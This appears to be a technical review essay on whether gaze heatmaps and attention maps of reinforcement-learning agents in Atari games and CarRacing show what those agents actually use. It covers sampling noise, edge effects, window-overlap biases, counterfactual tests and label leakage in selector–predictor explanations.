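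The position of a cloud of gaze points is more informative than its width. If the mean holds steady, the average vertical position of 2,000 looks has a standard error of 33/√2,000, or about 0.7 pixels, so sampling is very unlikely to produce an offset large enough to see. The upward shift in Pong is probably a property of that agent's policy, but the spread around it may be almost entirely noise.

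Since σ stayed fixed, the scattering in CarRacing must have come from changes in the mean. Noise of constant width around a single mean would produce one round cloud, so at that stage the network was sending the gaze to different places at different times.

The later borders may be related to the truncated normal distribution, which allows no draws beyond set limits. If the mean moves close to a limit, the looks cluster beside it and stop abruptly, which would resemble a straight border on a heatmap. But limits at −1 and 1 should coincide with the edges of the image, and the reported borders do not. Nobody has tested this explanation, which works only if the program placed the limits inside the image.

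### What the edges of the frame do to a map

When a patch would extend past the edge of the frame, the sensor of the Glimpse-Based Actor-Critic shifts it back inside. Querido and colleagues found that this works better than filling the missing area with a constant value. Because of the shift, different gaze locations can produce exactly the same glimpse.

The centre of a 40-pixel patch must be at least 20 pixels from every edge. At any given height in a Pong frame, the sensor therefore returns identical pixels whether the agent chooses a point 5 or 15 pixels from the left side. In each corner, all 400 locations in a 20 × 20 square give the same view. A centre map records these as different places, although choosing between them does not change what the agent sees.

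This hardly matters in Pong, because the gaze stays near the middle, but it could matter a great deal in CarRacing, where the frame is smaller. The best CarRacing agent used two patches and a glimpse size of 40, so the centre of its sharpest patch could occupy only the inner 56 × 56 pixels of the 96 × 96 frame. The other 66% of possible gaze locations are in the outer band, where moving the gaze towards or away from the nearest edge doesn't change the sharp patch. The larger patch is 80 pixels wide, so it can move at most 16 pixels horizontally or vertically.

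When two locations give the same view, training does little to favour one over the other. The mean could therefore drift across that band with little effect on the score, and a heatmap would show the drift as a change in attention. This might explain part of the scatter in CarRacing. To check, one could plot the centre of the sharpest patch after the sensor has moved it. If the scattered locations collapsed onto a few lines and corners, much of the apparent movement would have made no difference to what the agent saw.

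### Why random gaze can produce a bright centre

Pixel maps have a central bias of their own, which depends on the size of the window. Any 50×50 window that fits inside an 84×84 frame must contain the central 16×16 pixels. The window's left edge can be at most 34 pixels from the left side of the frame, and its right edge must be at least 50 pixels from that side, so the 16 columns in between are always in view. The same holds for the rows. These central pixels therefore get a count at every step, even if the agent chooses its windows at random.

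Shang and Ryoo place the top-left corner of the window on a 4×4 grid. If the 16 positions are evenly spaced and reach all four edges of the frame, random gaze gives the following results:

| Window | Share of frame in view | Overlap of neighbouring windows | Most-seen pixels | Least-seen pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20×20 | 6% | None | 1 step in 16 | Never |
| 30×30 | 13% | 40% | 1 step in 4 | 1 step in 16 |
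| 50×50 | 35% | 77% | Every step | 1 step in 16 |

With 50×50 windows, the centre is 16 times as bright as the corners, and the brightness drops in steps between them. With 30×30 windows, random gaze produces a grid of nine bright squares where windows overlap in both directions. A viewer unaware of the overlap could easily mistake those squares for nine objects that interested the agent. With 20×20 windows, the map is almost flat, except for narrow gaps between positions that no window covers.

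A bright centre in a 50×50 map is therefore not evidence that the agent prefers the centre. The outer parts are more useful. If the left side is much brighter than the right, the agent chose left-hand windows more often, because random choice would make the two sides equal.

### What adding up over time removes

A heatmap records how often the agent looked at each place, but not when. For example, an agent with 20×20 windows might follow a ball perfectly in a game where the ball spends equal time in each of the 16 positions. If a second agent followed the same list of gaze locations in shuffled order, it would look at each position as often as the first, so their heatmaps would be identical. But the first agent would have the ball in view at every step, while the second would have it in view only by chance, about one step in 16.

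More generally, if the tracker spends a fraction pᵢ of its time at position i, shuffling the order leaves the ball in view for a fraction

Σᵢ pᵢ²

of the steps. If the ball spends half its time in one position and divides the rest evenly among the other 15, this comes to 27%. If the ball never leaves one position, it comes to 100%, and shuffling changes nothing. So summing over time destroys the most information when the map is broad, and broad maps are the ones that people interpret as signs of tracking.

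For Boxing and Freeway, Shang and Ryoo's frame sequences and videos of whole episodes are better evidence of tracking than their heatmaps. The sequences, shown below the heatmaps, have the window marked in the frames, so a reader can see whether it moves when the character moves. The broad heatmaps are equally consistent with a window that tracks the character and one that wanders.

The same difficulty affects the Space Invaders map from the Glimpse-Based Actor-Critic. The lower rows of enemies shift up and down during the game, because the formation advances down the screen while the player destroys its lowest members. With vertical noise of 33 pixels, a summed map could look much the same whether the gaze followed those rows or rested near the middle and crossed them whenever they passed through.

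Summing also gives every step equal weight. If an agent makes 20 decisive looks in a game of 2,000 steps, they contribute 1% of the counts and may be too faint to see when they are spread over several places. A long wait between rallies, however, leaves a bright spot.

Researchers can recover some of the lost information by mapping gaze relative to the ball. They subtract the ball's position from the gaze location at each step and plot the differences. If the agent tracks the ball perfectly and there is no sampling noise, every point falls at zero. With the Glimpse-Based Actor-Critic's noise, perfect tracking produces a cloud around zero about as wide as the noise. If the gaze ignores the ball, the cloud is wider because it also includes the ball's movements. Researchers can then shuffle the order of the gaze locations and plot the differences again. If the original cloud is no tighter than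 the shuffled one, the gaze was not following the ball.

The agent chooses each location one step before using it, so this comparison should use the ball's position in the frame that the glimpse came from. Using the previous frame would make an agent that correctly anticipates the ball seem inaccurate.

### Measuring how concentrated the gaze is

A single number can summarize how unevenly an agent spreads its looks. Shang and Ryoo use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and compare the agent's choices with a uniform distribution over the 16 window positions. If pᵢ is the fraction of steps at position i,

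D = Σᵢ pᵢ ln( pᵢ / (1/16) ) = ln 16 − H(p)

where H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ is the entropy of the choices. D is zero when the agent uses all positions equally. It reaches its maximum, ln 16 ≈ 2.77, when the agent uses only one.

| Gaze | D |
|---|---|
| Always the same position | 2.77 |
| Two positions equally | 2.08 |
| Four positions equally | 1.39 |
| Half the time at one, the rest evenly among the others | 0.73 |
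| All 16 equally | 0 |

Shang and Ryoo calculated D for 26 games. For each window size, they did five training runs per game and evaluated each trained agent ten times, for a total of 1,300 evaluation runs. D was above 0.5 for all the learned policies. With natural logarithms, an even spread over about 9.7 positions (16/e^0.5) gives a D of 0.5, so every policy was more selective than one that used ten positions equally.

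Chance cannot explain this unless the games were extremely short. If an agent chose positions at random, the expected value of D after n looks would be roughly 15/(2n), or less than 0.01 after 1,000 looks. Shang and Ryoo therefore have good reason to conclude that the agents preferred some positions to others.

Their further conclusions are less secure. They take the tall peak near the maximum in the histogram of D as support for fixation, meaning that the agent keeps its gaze on a useful place, but D does not depend on which place the agent chose. A window stuck in an empty corner scores 2.77, the same as a window fixed on the gunsight in Battlezone. SUGARL's DQN version picks the window position with the highest estimated value, so if training left one position with a slightly higher estimate than the others in every situation, the gaze would never move. The peak may therefore include agents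 that never learned to move their gaze as well as agents that learned to fixate.

Skilled and aimless gaze can both give a D of zero. The perfect ball tracker scores zero, and so do its shuffled copy and a window that scans the screen in a fixed order. Using D to rank agents by how purposeful their gaze is would put the motionless agent first and the perfect tracker last.

D was lower for larger windows, and Shang and Ryoo conclude that an agent with a large window doesn't need to adjust its attention often. D doesn't support this conclusion, because it doesn't measure how often the gaze moves. An agent could stay at each of 16 positions for one sixteenth of the game, moving its gaze only 15 times, and D would be zero. If an agent instead alternated between two positions at every step, D would be 2.08.

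Overlap between window positions could explain the trend more simply. If the positions are evenly spaced, a move to a neighbouring position replaces everything in a 20×20 window but only 23% of the pixels in a 50×50 window. With the larger window, several positions show nearly the same thing and should have nearly the same estimated value, so small differences between frames can change which one the agent chooses. D would then fall even if what the agent saw hardly changed. Reporting the fraction of steps on which the window moved, and the fraction of pixels that changed when it did, would test both explanations.

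### Making a map that readers can check

For an agent that samples its gaze, the most useful addition is a separate plot of the means. The network already computes them, so saving them adds only two numbers per step to the log. If the Pong agent's means form a small dot just above the centre, it held its gaze nearly still and the cloud in the published map is noise. If they form a vertical streak, the gaze moved with something. If only the sampled locations were saved, the variance formula gives a rougher answer, since subtracting σ² from the measured variance leaves the variance due to movement of the mean.

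FoAViS, Hassler and colleagues' still-image system, avoids part of the problem. Its location policy assigns a probability to each cell of a 64×64 grid and draws the next gaze location from those probabilities. The spread of the agent's looks is therefore learned rather than fixed in advance, and researchers can plot the probabilities directly.

Hassler and colleagues also show their maps relative to a baseline. They divide how often the system looks at each place by how often uniform random gaze would land there, so a value of 3 means three times as often as chance. They leave out the first of the four looks at each image because the system always starts at the centre. Including it would have put a quarter of all looks at a point the policy did not choose.

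The right baseline depends on how the agent works. Uniform gaze suits FoAViS, which can choose any cell on its grid. For SUGARL, the baseline should be a pixel map of randomly chosen windows of the same size, because comparing the real map with it removes the bright centre and the grid of squares. For the Glimpse-Based Actor-Critic, a better baseline would be the same agent with its mean fixed at its average position and sampling left on. Wherever the real map matched that baseline, it would give no evidence that the gaze responded to the game.

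Readers also need maps from more than one training run, since two agents with the same design can learn different habits. Hassler and colleagues trained each model three times and found similar patterns across the runs. Each of their maps combines looks at between 2,000 and 10,000 images. Querido and colleagues also did three training runs for each setting, but their Atari maps show episodes played by their best agents, and they present the CarRacing maps as one example of how the gaze developed. So it is unclear whether the borders appear whenever this agent learns CarRacing or appeared only in that run.

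Heatmaps from different runs should be shown side by side rather than averaged. If three agents each fixed their gaze on a different corner, the averaged map would show three moderately bright corners, as if one agent had divided its attention among them.

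## The case that gaze shows what an agent uses

Unlike a full-frame agent, a hard-attention agent leaves a list of every part of the screen it read. Pan, Yonekura and Kuniyoshi (2026), whose hard-attention model *EVA* classifies photographs, call such a list "an auditable record of what evidence was requested to support a decision". They contrast it with explanations that researchers construct afterwards, which they consider brittle and sometimes misleading.

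The usual explanation of that kind is a saliency map, which estimates how strongly each part of the frame affects the agent's output. One method blurs a small spot at position (i, j), runs the network again and measures how far the action probabilities π move:

S(i, j) = ½ × ‖π(frame blurred at i, j) − π(original frame)‖²

A saliency map made by altering parts of the image depends on how the researcher alters them. In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) add that such a map cannot reveal a decision that rests on something being absent. If an agent enters a corridor because it contains no enemy, blurring the empty corridor leaves it just as empty, so the map does not highlight it. A record of the agent's gaze would show that it checked the corridor.

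### What a record of patches proves

The argument can be made exact. Suppose two recordings of a game match at every pixel inside the agent's patches and differ anywhere else. The agent starts with the same gaze location in both, so its first glimpses are identical. Its memory is then identical too, and so are the probabilities for its first action and its next gaze location. If the random draws also come out the same, the second glimpses match, and the reasoning repeats at every later step. Therefore

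π(aₜ | recording 1) = π(aₜ | recording 2)

at every step t, whatever the unread pixels contain. No experiment is needed, because the equality follows from how the agent is wired. It supports claims of exclusion, such as "this agent never read the score".

If a map counts how often each pixel was in view, a total of zero means that the pixel was never in view, however long the period covered. A map of gaze centres can't show this unless the full width of every patch is added. For example, the gaze of the Pong agent of Querido and colleagues stays slightly above the middle of the screen. If its gaze is ten pixels above the middle, its 160-pixel outer patch reaches up to row 15 of 210. The score is at the top of the frame, so the agent may well have the lower part of the numerals in view, at low resolution, even though its heatmap shows a cloud far below them.

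The record must also go back to the last time the agent's memory was empty, and it must include inputs other than pixels. Mott and colleagues' Atari agent receives its previous reward as a number at every step, so it could keep track of the score even with the score display blacked out.

An agent that never looks at the score may still keep track of it. A Pong agent could have patches that never touch the numerals and receive no reward signal during play, but still see the ball leave the court at the end of each rally and have a recurrent memory. If a researcher repaints the numerals from 3–18 to 18–3, this agent's play cannot change. But the agent could have counted the points as they happened, and it might play differently when it is losing. Gaze can therefore rule out the use of particular pixels, but the agent may get the information they show in another way.

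People who hold this view argue that an agent that can take in only a little should learn to look at what it needs, so the bright parts of its heatmap should show what it uses. Work on still images supports this. Hassler and colleagues found that learned gaze picked more informative regions than random gaze or hand-written rules did, and that their system learned on its own to avoid places it had already looked at. However, Pan and colleagues warn that a stronger feature extractor can raise accuracy while reducing the need for informative looks so much that the location policy collapses. A bright area is therefore better evidence of use when the agent struggles without it than when the agent can manage with almost any view.

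### Masked Pong and SUGARL's windows

Two game-playing systems have the exclusion guarantee in a simple form. In *An Approach to Partial Observability in Games*, Gilmour, Plotkin and Smith (2021) covered two-thirds of the Pong screen and let a DQN choose which third to see. The thirds were horizontal bands in one version and vertical strips in the other. The network had one output head for the paddle and one for the mask, and its only reward was the game score. It reached the top score of 21, and did so sooner when it had first mastered the game with the whole screen visible.

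This agent has no recurrent memory. It receives four frames at a time, and the visible parts of those frames completely determine its choice, so they contain everything it could have reacted to. Training history complicates this slightly, because an agent that first trained on the full screen may have learned patterns involving the opponent that still shape its play when the opponent is hidden.

| Horizontal bands | Share of looks | Vertical strips | Share of looks |
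|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 26% | Left (opponent) | 27% |
| Middle | 33% | Middle | 19% |
| Bottom | 41% | Right (own paddle) | 54% |

Gilmour and colleagues infer from the vertical counts that the agent needs to see its own side much of the time, either to locate its paddle or to defend against incoming balls. The counts cannot distinguish these reasons, because the paddle and an incoming ball appear in the same strip. Frame sequences are more informative, showing that just before the agent scored, the visible strip moved across the screen with the ball and then returned to the agent's paddle. But the published sequences come only from rallies the agent won.

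SUGARL has the same guarantee only when its optional peripheral view, which shows the rest of the frame at low resolution, is turned off. Shang and Ryoo compare the gaze of agents without that view to human eye movements. They liken it to fixation in Battlezone, where a nearly motionless window can supply what the player needs for aiming, and to smooth pursuit in Boxing and Freeway.

For these agents, the exclusion argument applies to each frame. If the window in Boxing surrounds the agent's own boxer, and the opponent appears neither in it nor in the views still in the stitched memory, then the next punch was not a response to seeing where the opponent stood. The argument is weaker at explaining why the window follows the boxer, because SUGARL's added penalty is smaller when the agent keeps its own movements in view.

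### A bottleneck that reads the frame first

The best-known evidence for this view comes from an agent without the guarantee. Mott and colleagues trained soft-attention agents on 57 Atari games. Convolutional layers, which have their own memory, turn the entire frame into a 27×20 grid of features. A separate LSTM, which chooses the actions, sends four queries to the grid. Each query gives every cell a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and returns the weighted sum of the features as a single list of numbers. The LSTM receives nothing else from the image. Despite this bottleneck, the agent's median score was 407% of the human level, against 285% for a conventional network without it.

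Across games, the agents attended to their own character, to enemies and to the score. In Ms. Pac-Man and Alien, they also attended to the maze paths ahead of the character, and they tried or took another path when a ghost was in the way. In Breakout and Space Invaders, attention stayed on a spot some distance from the player, and the agent moved when a ball or bullet crossed it. Mott and colleagues call these spots trip-wires. A saliency map could miss them because there is usually nothing at the spot to blur.

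To test whether attention guided the agent's actions or merely accompanied them, the researchers pasted a picture of an enemy fish into the video feed of Seaquest, at a time and place where no fish had ever appeared in training. The agent attended to the fish, moved towards it and fired. The shot could not remove the fish, which was only a picture, and the agent turned back and fired again. The agent passed this counterfactual test, but the test was a single sequence, and an ordinary full-frame agent might also shoot at a new fish. The test shows that the agent responds to fish in general and attends to them as it does so.

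A second test measured how much the agent relies on the dark areas of its attention map. The researchers set every weight below a tenth of the map's maximum to zero and had the agent play 15 games on each of four titles. Its scores were 88% of normal in Breakout, 89% in Ms. Pac-Man, 116% in Seaquest and 98% in Space Invaders, with uncertainties of 11 to 29 points. The agent evidently does not depend much on information from faintly weighted cells, though the results are also consistent with a loss of a tenth or more in some games.

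Judging by the layer sizes that Mott and colleagues list, however, each cell draws directly on an area about 36 pixels square, and the memory in the grid can pass information one cell further at every step. A bright cell may therefore carry information about an object in a dark part of the frame, and removing the dark cells would leave that information in place.

Mott and colleagues also made saliency maps of the same agent by blurring parts of the screen, and the two kinds of map largely agreed. In Ms. Pac-Man, blurring near the character changed the action probabilities, and one query's attention covered the same area. Blurring further along the paths mostly changed the agent's estimate of future reward, and this area matched the attention of the query that scanned ahead through the maze. An actor-critic agent uses that estimate in training, not to choose its moves. So the scanning that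 looks most like planning may have had more to do with predicting the score than with choosing a direction. They say that the maps do not necessarily give a complete explanation.

### Driving by the positions of ten patches

Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020), in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, made the bottleneck much narrower. Their agent shrinks each frame to 96×96 pixels and cuts it into 529 overlapping 7×7 patches. It splits one vote from each patch among all the patches, in proportions that depend on their contents. The controller, an LSTM with 16 units, receives only the centre coordinates of the ten patches with the most votes, which is 20 numbers per frame. Gradients can't pass through the step that picks the top ten, so the researchers trained the agent's 3,667 weights by evolution, keeping and varying the sets of weights that scored well.

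Even a patch that isn't selected contributes to the scoring and can change which ten are selected, so a picture of those ten can't show that the agent ignored the rest.

On CarRacing it averaged 914 over 100 test drives, where 900 counts as solving the game. The chosen patches lay mostly along the edge of the road and shifted to the bends before the car turned. If the agent really drives by the road's edge, altering the rest of the scene should do little harm. Tang and colleagues tested this on trained agents without retraining them:

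| Agent | Original | Shifted colours | Black bars at the sides | Red blob on the grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten patches | 914 ± 15 | 866 ± 112 | 900 ± 35 | 898 ± 53 |
| World model | 901 ± 37 | 655 ± 353 | 166 ± 137 | 446 ± 299 |
| World model, evolved as a whole | 859 ± 79 | 442 ± 362 | 675 ± 254 | 833 ± 135 |
| PPO | 865 ± 159 | 505 ± 464 | 615 ± 217 | 855 ± 172 |

The world-model agents act on a compressed description of the whole frame. The prediction held for the ten-patch agent in all three scenes. That agent differed clearly from the others with the bars and colours, but much less with the blob, which also hardly affected PPO, an agent with no attention bottleneck. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they chose alterations that suit an attention-based agent and left the important objects unchanged.

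One of the agent's failures supports their view better than its successes do. When they drew a fake lane beside the real one, the agent attended to the fake lane, crossed over and drove on it. This is what we would expect if the agent steers by the positions of the patches it attends to.

Another failure shows how easily a reader could misinterpret the winning patches. Tang and colleagues replaced the grass with random noise and trained new agents. All the winning patches fell on the noise and none on the road, yet the agents still drove along the road, scoring 452 with five patches, 577 with ten and 660 with twenty. The positions of the noisy patches probably reveal where the road is not, with more patches tracing its outline better. The highlighted patches therefore leave out an object whose position the agents probably use.

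In the companion game, DoomTakeCover, monsters throw fireballs from across a room while the agent dodges left and right. The ten-patch agent highlighted the fireballs, but *Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects* (Pinto and Tavares, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that it watched them in order to dodge. The agent in that paper divides the frame into regions of similar colour and passes the controller the coordinates of one region. In Doom, it picked the rightmost monster and moved rhythmically from side to side. Reducing the picture to eight colours had already removed the fireballs. The agent still survived about as long as a ten-patch agent that Pinto and Tavares trained with the same budget, scoring 931 against 959, a difference well within chance.

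The trick works because monsters aim at where the agent is standing, so an agent that keeps moving is usually gone when the fireball lands. Pinto and Tavares suggest that the ten-patch agent's controller may also rely on rhythmic movement and ignore the fireball coordinates it receives. They did not test this, but it would be easy to feed the controller false fireball positions and see whether it still dodges. Their own agent poses the opposite problem, because a map of its attention would never include a fireball, even though fireballs are needed to explain why it keeps moving. Its movement evolved over many generations to avoid fireballs without the agent needing to see them.

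### The claim in recent robotics

Designers still present attention as a built-in explanation, often without the hard selection needed to exclude parts of the input. *Pay Attention to What and Where?* (2025) adds a module to vision-based agents that computes an attention mask from the whole observation, and describes the resulting model as interpretable.

In *Gaze on the Prize*, Lee, Chuang and colleagues (2025) similarly claim that their method for simulated robot arms gives "explainable visualizations of the cues driving the agent's actions". A convolutional network first processes the whole camera image. A small module then chooses five numbers that define an oval bell curve over the resulting features, and multiplies each feature by the curve's height at that feature's position. To try to tie gaze directly to what matters for the task, the researchers find pairs of moments that resemble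 each other but led to different rewards, and train the module to move the curve towards whatever distinguishes them.

Attention works well as a training method. On a task in which the arm pokes a cube with a peg, the agent reached 50% success with 2.52 times the sample efficiency of one without attention. The evidence that gaze shows what the agent uses is weaker. Attention follows a bell curve, which never falls to zero. Three standard deviations from the centre, its height is still about 1% of the peak, and later layers can amplify a faint feature, so the agent can still use features outside the bright spot. The position of the curve also depends on the entire image. The size of the bright spot is partly the designers' choice, since training penalizes the curve for departing from a preset width.

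Lee and colleagues also trained agents on scenes cluttered with objects that resembled the important ones. In the cluttered version of a task where the agent pushes a T-shaped block, the full method learned the task. Agents with attention but not the extra training signal failed, and did worse than agents with no attention. These trials measured task success. To test the explanation, one could move a distractor around in the dark part of a trained agent's gaze map and record whether the arm's movements change.

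## The case that a heatmap only suggests hypotheses

When Mott and colleagues described trip-wires in Breakout and Space Invaders, they inferred the agent's strategy from a pattern of attention. Atrey, Clary and Jensen object to that step in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019). They accept that a saliency map can give a researcher ideas about what an agent is doing, but they want those ideas tested by experiment before anyone treats them as explanations.

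### Forty-six claims and three tests

Atrey and colleagues reviewed 90 papers on saliency maps in reinforcement learning and found 46 claims about Atari and driving agents in 11 of them. In all 46, the papers treated the bright areas as the agent's focus. In 40, they also proposed what the agent had learned or why it acted, but only three of these came with more direct evidence. Nine of the claims rest on attention maps, including the trip-wires. The survey lists no test for any of the nine, although Mott and colleagues arguably ran one when they pasted a fish into Seaquest.

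No experiment could settle some of these claims. According to one paper, a Seaquest agent noticed a diver, mistook it for an enemy and shot at it. It is unclear how an agent that mistakes divers for enemies would behave differently from one that fires at anything in its path.

The survey also includes a good example of a falsifiable claim. Annasamy and Sycara suspected from their maps that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorized positions, so they added a pellet beside a path the agent had followed in training. The agent made its usual moves and left the pellet uneaten. If it had turned aside to eat the pellet, that would have been evidence against memorization.

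Atrey and colleagues partly blame the viewer's expectations. People understand games in terms of objects and intentions, so they readily assume that a bright spot on a ball means the network represents a ball. Viewers can easily read the gaze maps of Querido and colleagues in the same way. The researchers saw a purpose in the Space Invaders map but could find none in the borders on the CarRacing map. The Space Invaders map contains no more evidence of purpose than the CarRacing map, but it happens to match how a human player would explain their own play.

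### Moving the bricks and rewriting the score

Atrey and colleagues recommend making claims testable by stating which objects are salient, what representation this implies the agent has learned, and what behaviour results from that representation. They applied this form to agents they trained on two games in ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets an experimenter set the position of every object. They could therefore change the game itself and let it draw a normal frame, instead of painting over pixels.

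In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and a gap through the wall lets the ball reach the bricks at the top. Saliency maps are often bright around such a gap. In one test, the bright area faded when the wall was moved left and grew stronger when it was moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original pattern. These results are evidence against the popular reading that the agent has learned to aim at the gap, because the bright area should then have followed the gap when the wall moved.

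The brightness evidently depended on the gap's position, not just its presence. However, the researchers measured saliency, not where the agent sent the ball. The agent may still aim the ball, although their result removes one piece of evidence that it does.

In Amidar, a game that resembles Pac-Man, the score display was often as bright on the heatmap as the agent's own character, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways: they reset it to zero every 5 to 20 steps, replaced it with random numbers at similar intervals, held it fixed, or counted it down from 3,000. They averaged 50 runs of 1,000 steps for each change. The changes harmed the agent's play to different degrees, usually because it died early, while the brightness of the score display stayed much the same. The correlation between the change in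 reward and the change in brightness ranged from 0.04 to 0.27.

This only partly undermines saliency maps, because the bright display did affect how the agent played. But the map couldn't show how the agent used the number on the display, or which changes to that number would do the most harm.

The other Amidar test concerned enemies, which seemed brighter when they were close to the agent. In the main analysis, which used maps made by masking whole objects, distance had no consistent relation to brightness. In the maps made by blurring, all five enemies were somewhat brighter when closer over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, with correlations between distance and brightness of −0.19 to −0.32. But when the researchers changed the enemies' positions, the correlations lay between −0.13 and 0.13. A viewer who attributed the pattern in ordinary play to distance would probably have been wrong, since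 something else may have varied along with distance.

### What carries over to gaze

These agents received the full frame and had no recurrent memory, so not all of the critique applies to a gaze heatmap. One complaint is that blurring or masking creates images the game could never produce, and a network's response to them may mean little. A gaze heatmap is made without editing the images. It counts the agent's actual choices of where to look, and with hard attention it can also rule out pixels the agent never read.

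In another respect, gaze heatmaps are weaker evidence than saliency maps. A saliency map starts from an estimate of how the input affects the output, whereas a gaze heatmap contains no information about the agent's actions. In the Glimpse-Based Actor-Critic, for example, the location network has its own memory, so if a researcher replaced the action network with a recording of the same joystick moves and kept the same random draws, the heatmap would be identical.

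A reason inferred from a bright area is still a hypothesis. "The agent looks near the middle because it needs both paddles" has the same form as "the agent highlights the gap because it is aiming", and it needs a test just as much.

### Looking without using, and using without looking

An agent can take in part of an image without using what is there. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) describes a Pong agent that won over 95% of the time. As the ball approached, the saliency map highlighted little besides the agent's own paddle, "not even the ball", although the ball was in plain view. The paper's explanation is that the ball and the opponent move so predictably that the agent hardly needs to watch them. Atrey and colleagues list this explanation among the claims that nobody had tested, though shifting the ball in a few frames would have been a first test.

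The opposite case, in which the map looks right, is more troubling. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained full-frame agents on Pong whose importance maps highlighted the ball and both paddles. When the researchers made the opponent's paddle invisible while it went on playing, the agents' performance dropped to the level of random play.

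The reason is that the game programs the opponent to follow the ball with a small delay. The heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle therefore have a correlation above 99%, and an agent can position its own paddle by watching the opponent's. Delfosse and colleagues noticed this in a second kind of agent, whose policy they could read as a decision tree. That agent compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. When they removed the opponent from its inputs and retrained it, the agent learned to play well.

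Hiding the opponent's paddle shows that the agents needed it, but they may also have used the ball. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, describe a gentler change that leaves the paddle visible but breaks the link between its movement and the ball's. Whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent, their program overwrites the opponent's vertical position in the console's memory with its previous value, so the opponent stands still. This makes the game no harder for a player who watches the ball.

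The Glimpse-Based Actor-Critic could have the same habit, since it usually has both the ball and the opponent's paddle in view. Its heatmap would look the same with or without the habit.

An action can also depend on something the agent is no longer looking at. The ball in Pong travels in straight lines between bounces, so an agent that sees it leave the opponent's paddle could work out where it will arrive, then watch its own paddle while moving into position. The heatmap would gain counts around the agent's paddle during the move, but the agent would have chosen the move using a glimpse from many steps earlier. Pairing each action with the gaze location at the same moment would therefore identify the wrong cause.

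### When the choice of location carries information

If an agent's gaze follows the ball perfectly, the ball is always in the middle of the patch, and the pixels look much the same at every step. The gaze coordinates give the ball's height. The Recurrent Attention Model's action output can use those coordinates, so the agent could in principle play Pong with its patch blanked, as long as something else kept the gaze on the ball.

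*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) reports an extreme version of this in image classification. The paper examines systems that train two networks together. A selector reads the whole image and picks a few pixels, and a predictor names the label from those pixels alone. Researchers present the picked pixels as an explanation of the label. One such system, L2X, picked a single pixel from each handwritten digit, and its predictor was right 96% of the time.

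The brightness of one pixel could never identify a digit that reliably. The selector itself was recognising the digit and encoding the answer in its choice of pixel. Choosing one of the 784 pixels in a 28×28 image can convey up to log₂ 784 ≈ 9.6 bits, and naming one of ten digits takes only log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. Jethani and colleagues proved that a training objective that penalises extra pixels favours this kind of encoding. If the image fully determines the label, and there are no more labels than pixels, the best solution never selects more than one pixel.

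*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) turns the problem into a definition. Let S be the selected parts of the input, x_S their contents and y the label. The selector leaks the label if

p(y | x_S, and the selector chose S) ≠ p(y | x_S)

That is, knowing that the selector chose these parts changes the probability of the label, beyond what their contents reveal.

In Pong, a selector that read the whole frame could pass the action network a patch of the top wall whenever the ball was above the agent's paddle, and a patch of the bottom wall whenever it was below. The action network would only have to move the paddle towards whichever wall it received. None of the patches would contain the ball, and the heatmap would have one bright spot on each wall.

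Jethani and colleagues also proved that joint training can hide inputs that determine which other inputs matter. For example, a Pong selector might show the ball when it is approaching and the agent's own paddle when the ball is moving away. The choice of patch then reveals the ball's direction, but direction never appears as important. In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) extended the proof to more general settings and derived a minimum rate at which such a system can misidentify the important inputs. Their remedy replaces the unselected inputs with random values from elsewhere in the data, so that the predictor can't easily detect which inputs the selector chose.

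Hard-attention agents have less scope for this, because their location policy never receives the whole frame and can encode only information from earlier glimpses. In the Glimpse-Based Actor-Critic, the location network could still signal the ball's remembered path by moving the glimpse up or down. That would change where the walls appear in the glimpse, and the action network could learn to infer the path from their position. The random spread of the gaze would make this signal noisier but not necessarily erase it.

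SUGARL has no recurrent network, but the agent could use the position of its window as a memory, storing up to 4 bits in each choice among 16 positions. If the agent places its window high after seeing the ball travel upwards, that position stays on the stitched canvas and can influence the next choice, even after the pixels that showed the ball have gone. The design makes this possible, but Shang and Ryoo's experiments don't establish whether it happens.

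EVAL-X, Jethani and colleagues' check for leakage, trains a separate predictor on randomly chosen parts of the input, so that the choice itself carries no information. It then gives this predictor the parts the selector chose. A similar check would work for SUGARL. One could train a new network to predict the agent's joystick actions from randomly placed windows, then test it on the agent's own windows. If it does much worse than the agent's action head would with the same pixels, the window positions may carry information. Ellinson and colleagues point out that such a predictor has to handle an enormous number of possible selections, but this is a minor problem with 16 window positions.

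### Ten sensible patches and a lost match

The ten-patch agent of Tang and colleagues is an extreme case, because its controller receives only the patches' positions. Querido and colleagues adapted it to Pong and trained it themselves. In the frame they show, the ten patches mark the three objects that matter (both paddles and the ball) and the score display. Yet the agent averaged −20.16 over its test matches, so it won less than one point per match. Their own agent averaged 19.82.

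Short training may explain the score. Tang and colleagues evolved their agent in populations of 256 candidates, and in CarRacing each candidate drove 16 times per generation. Querido and colleagues could not run a complete session, so they trained their copy for only as many hours as their own agent had needed. In CarRacing the copy scored 519, against the published 914, and the wide spread of its scores suggests that it was still learning. They also suspect that the controller was too small for Atari games and that settings such as patch size needed tuning. These problems are not evidence against the ten-patch design.

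The case still shows that an agent can select the right objects and play about as badly as the game allows. Anyone who saw only the highlighted frame would probably have thought the agent was competent. The agent may have failed because the controller receives the positions in order of importance, without labels. If the ball ranks third in one frame and sixth in the next, its position is among the controller's 20 numbers, but the controller can't reliably identify which pair it is.

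Querido and colleagues suspect that selecting patches on the score display hurt the agent's play, since the CarRacing agent did not select the equivalent part of its screen. But Mott and colleagues' agents also attended to the score and played far above human level. How we interpret attention to the score can therefore depend on whether the agent wins. Retraining the agent with the score covered would show whether the numerals did any harm.

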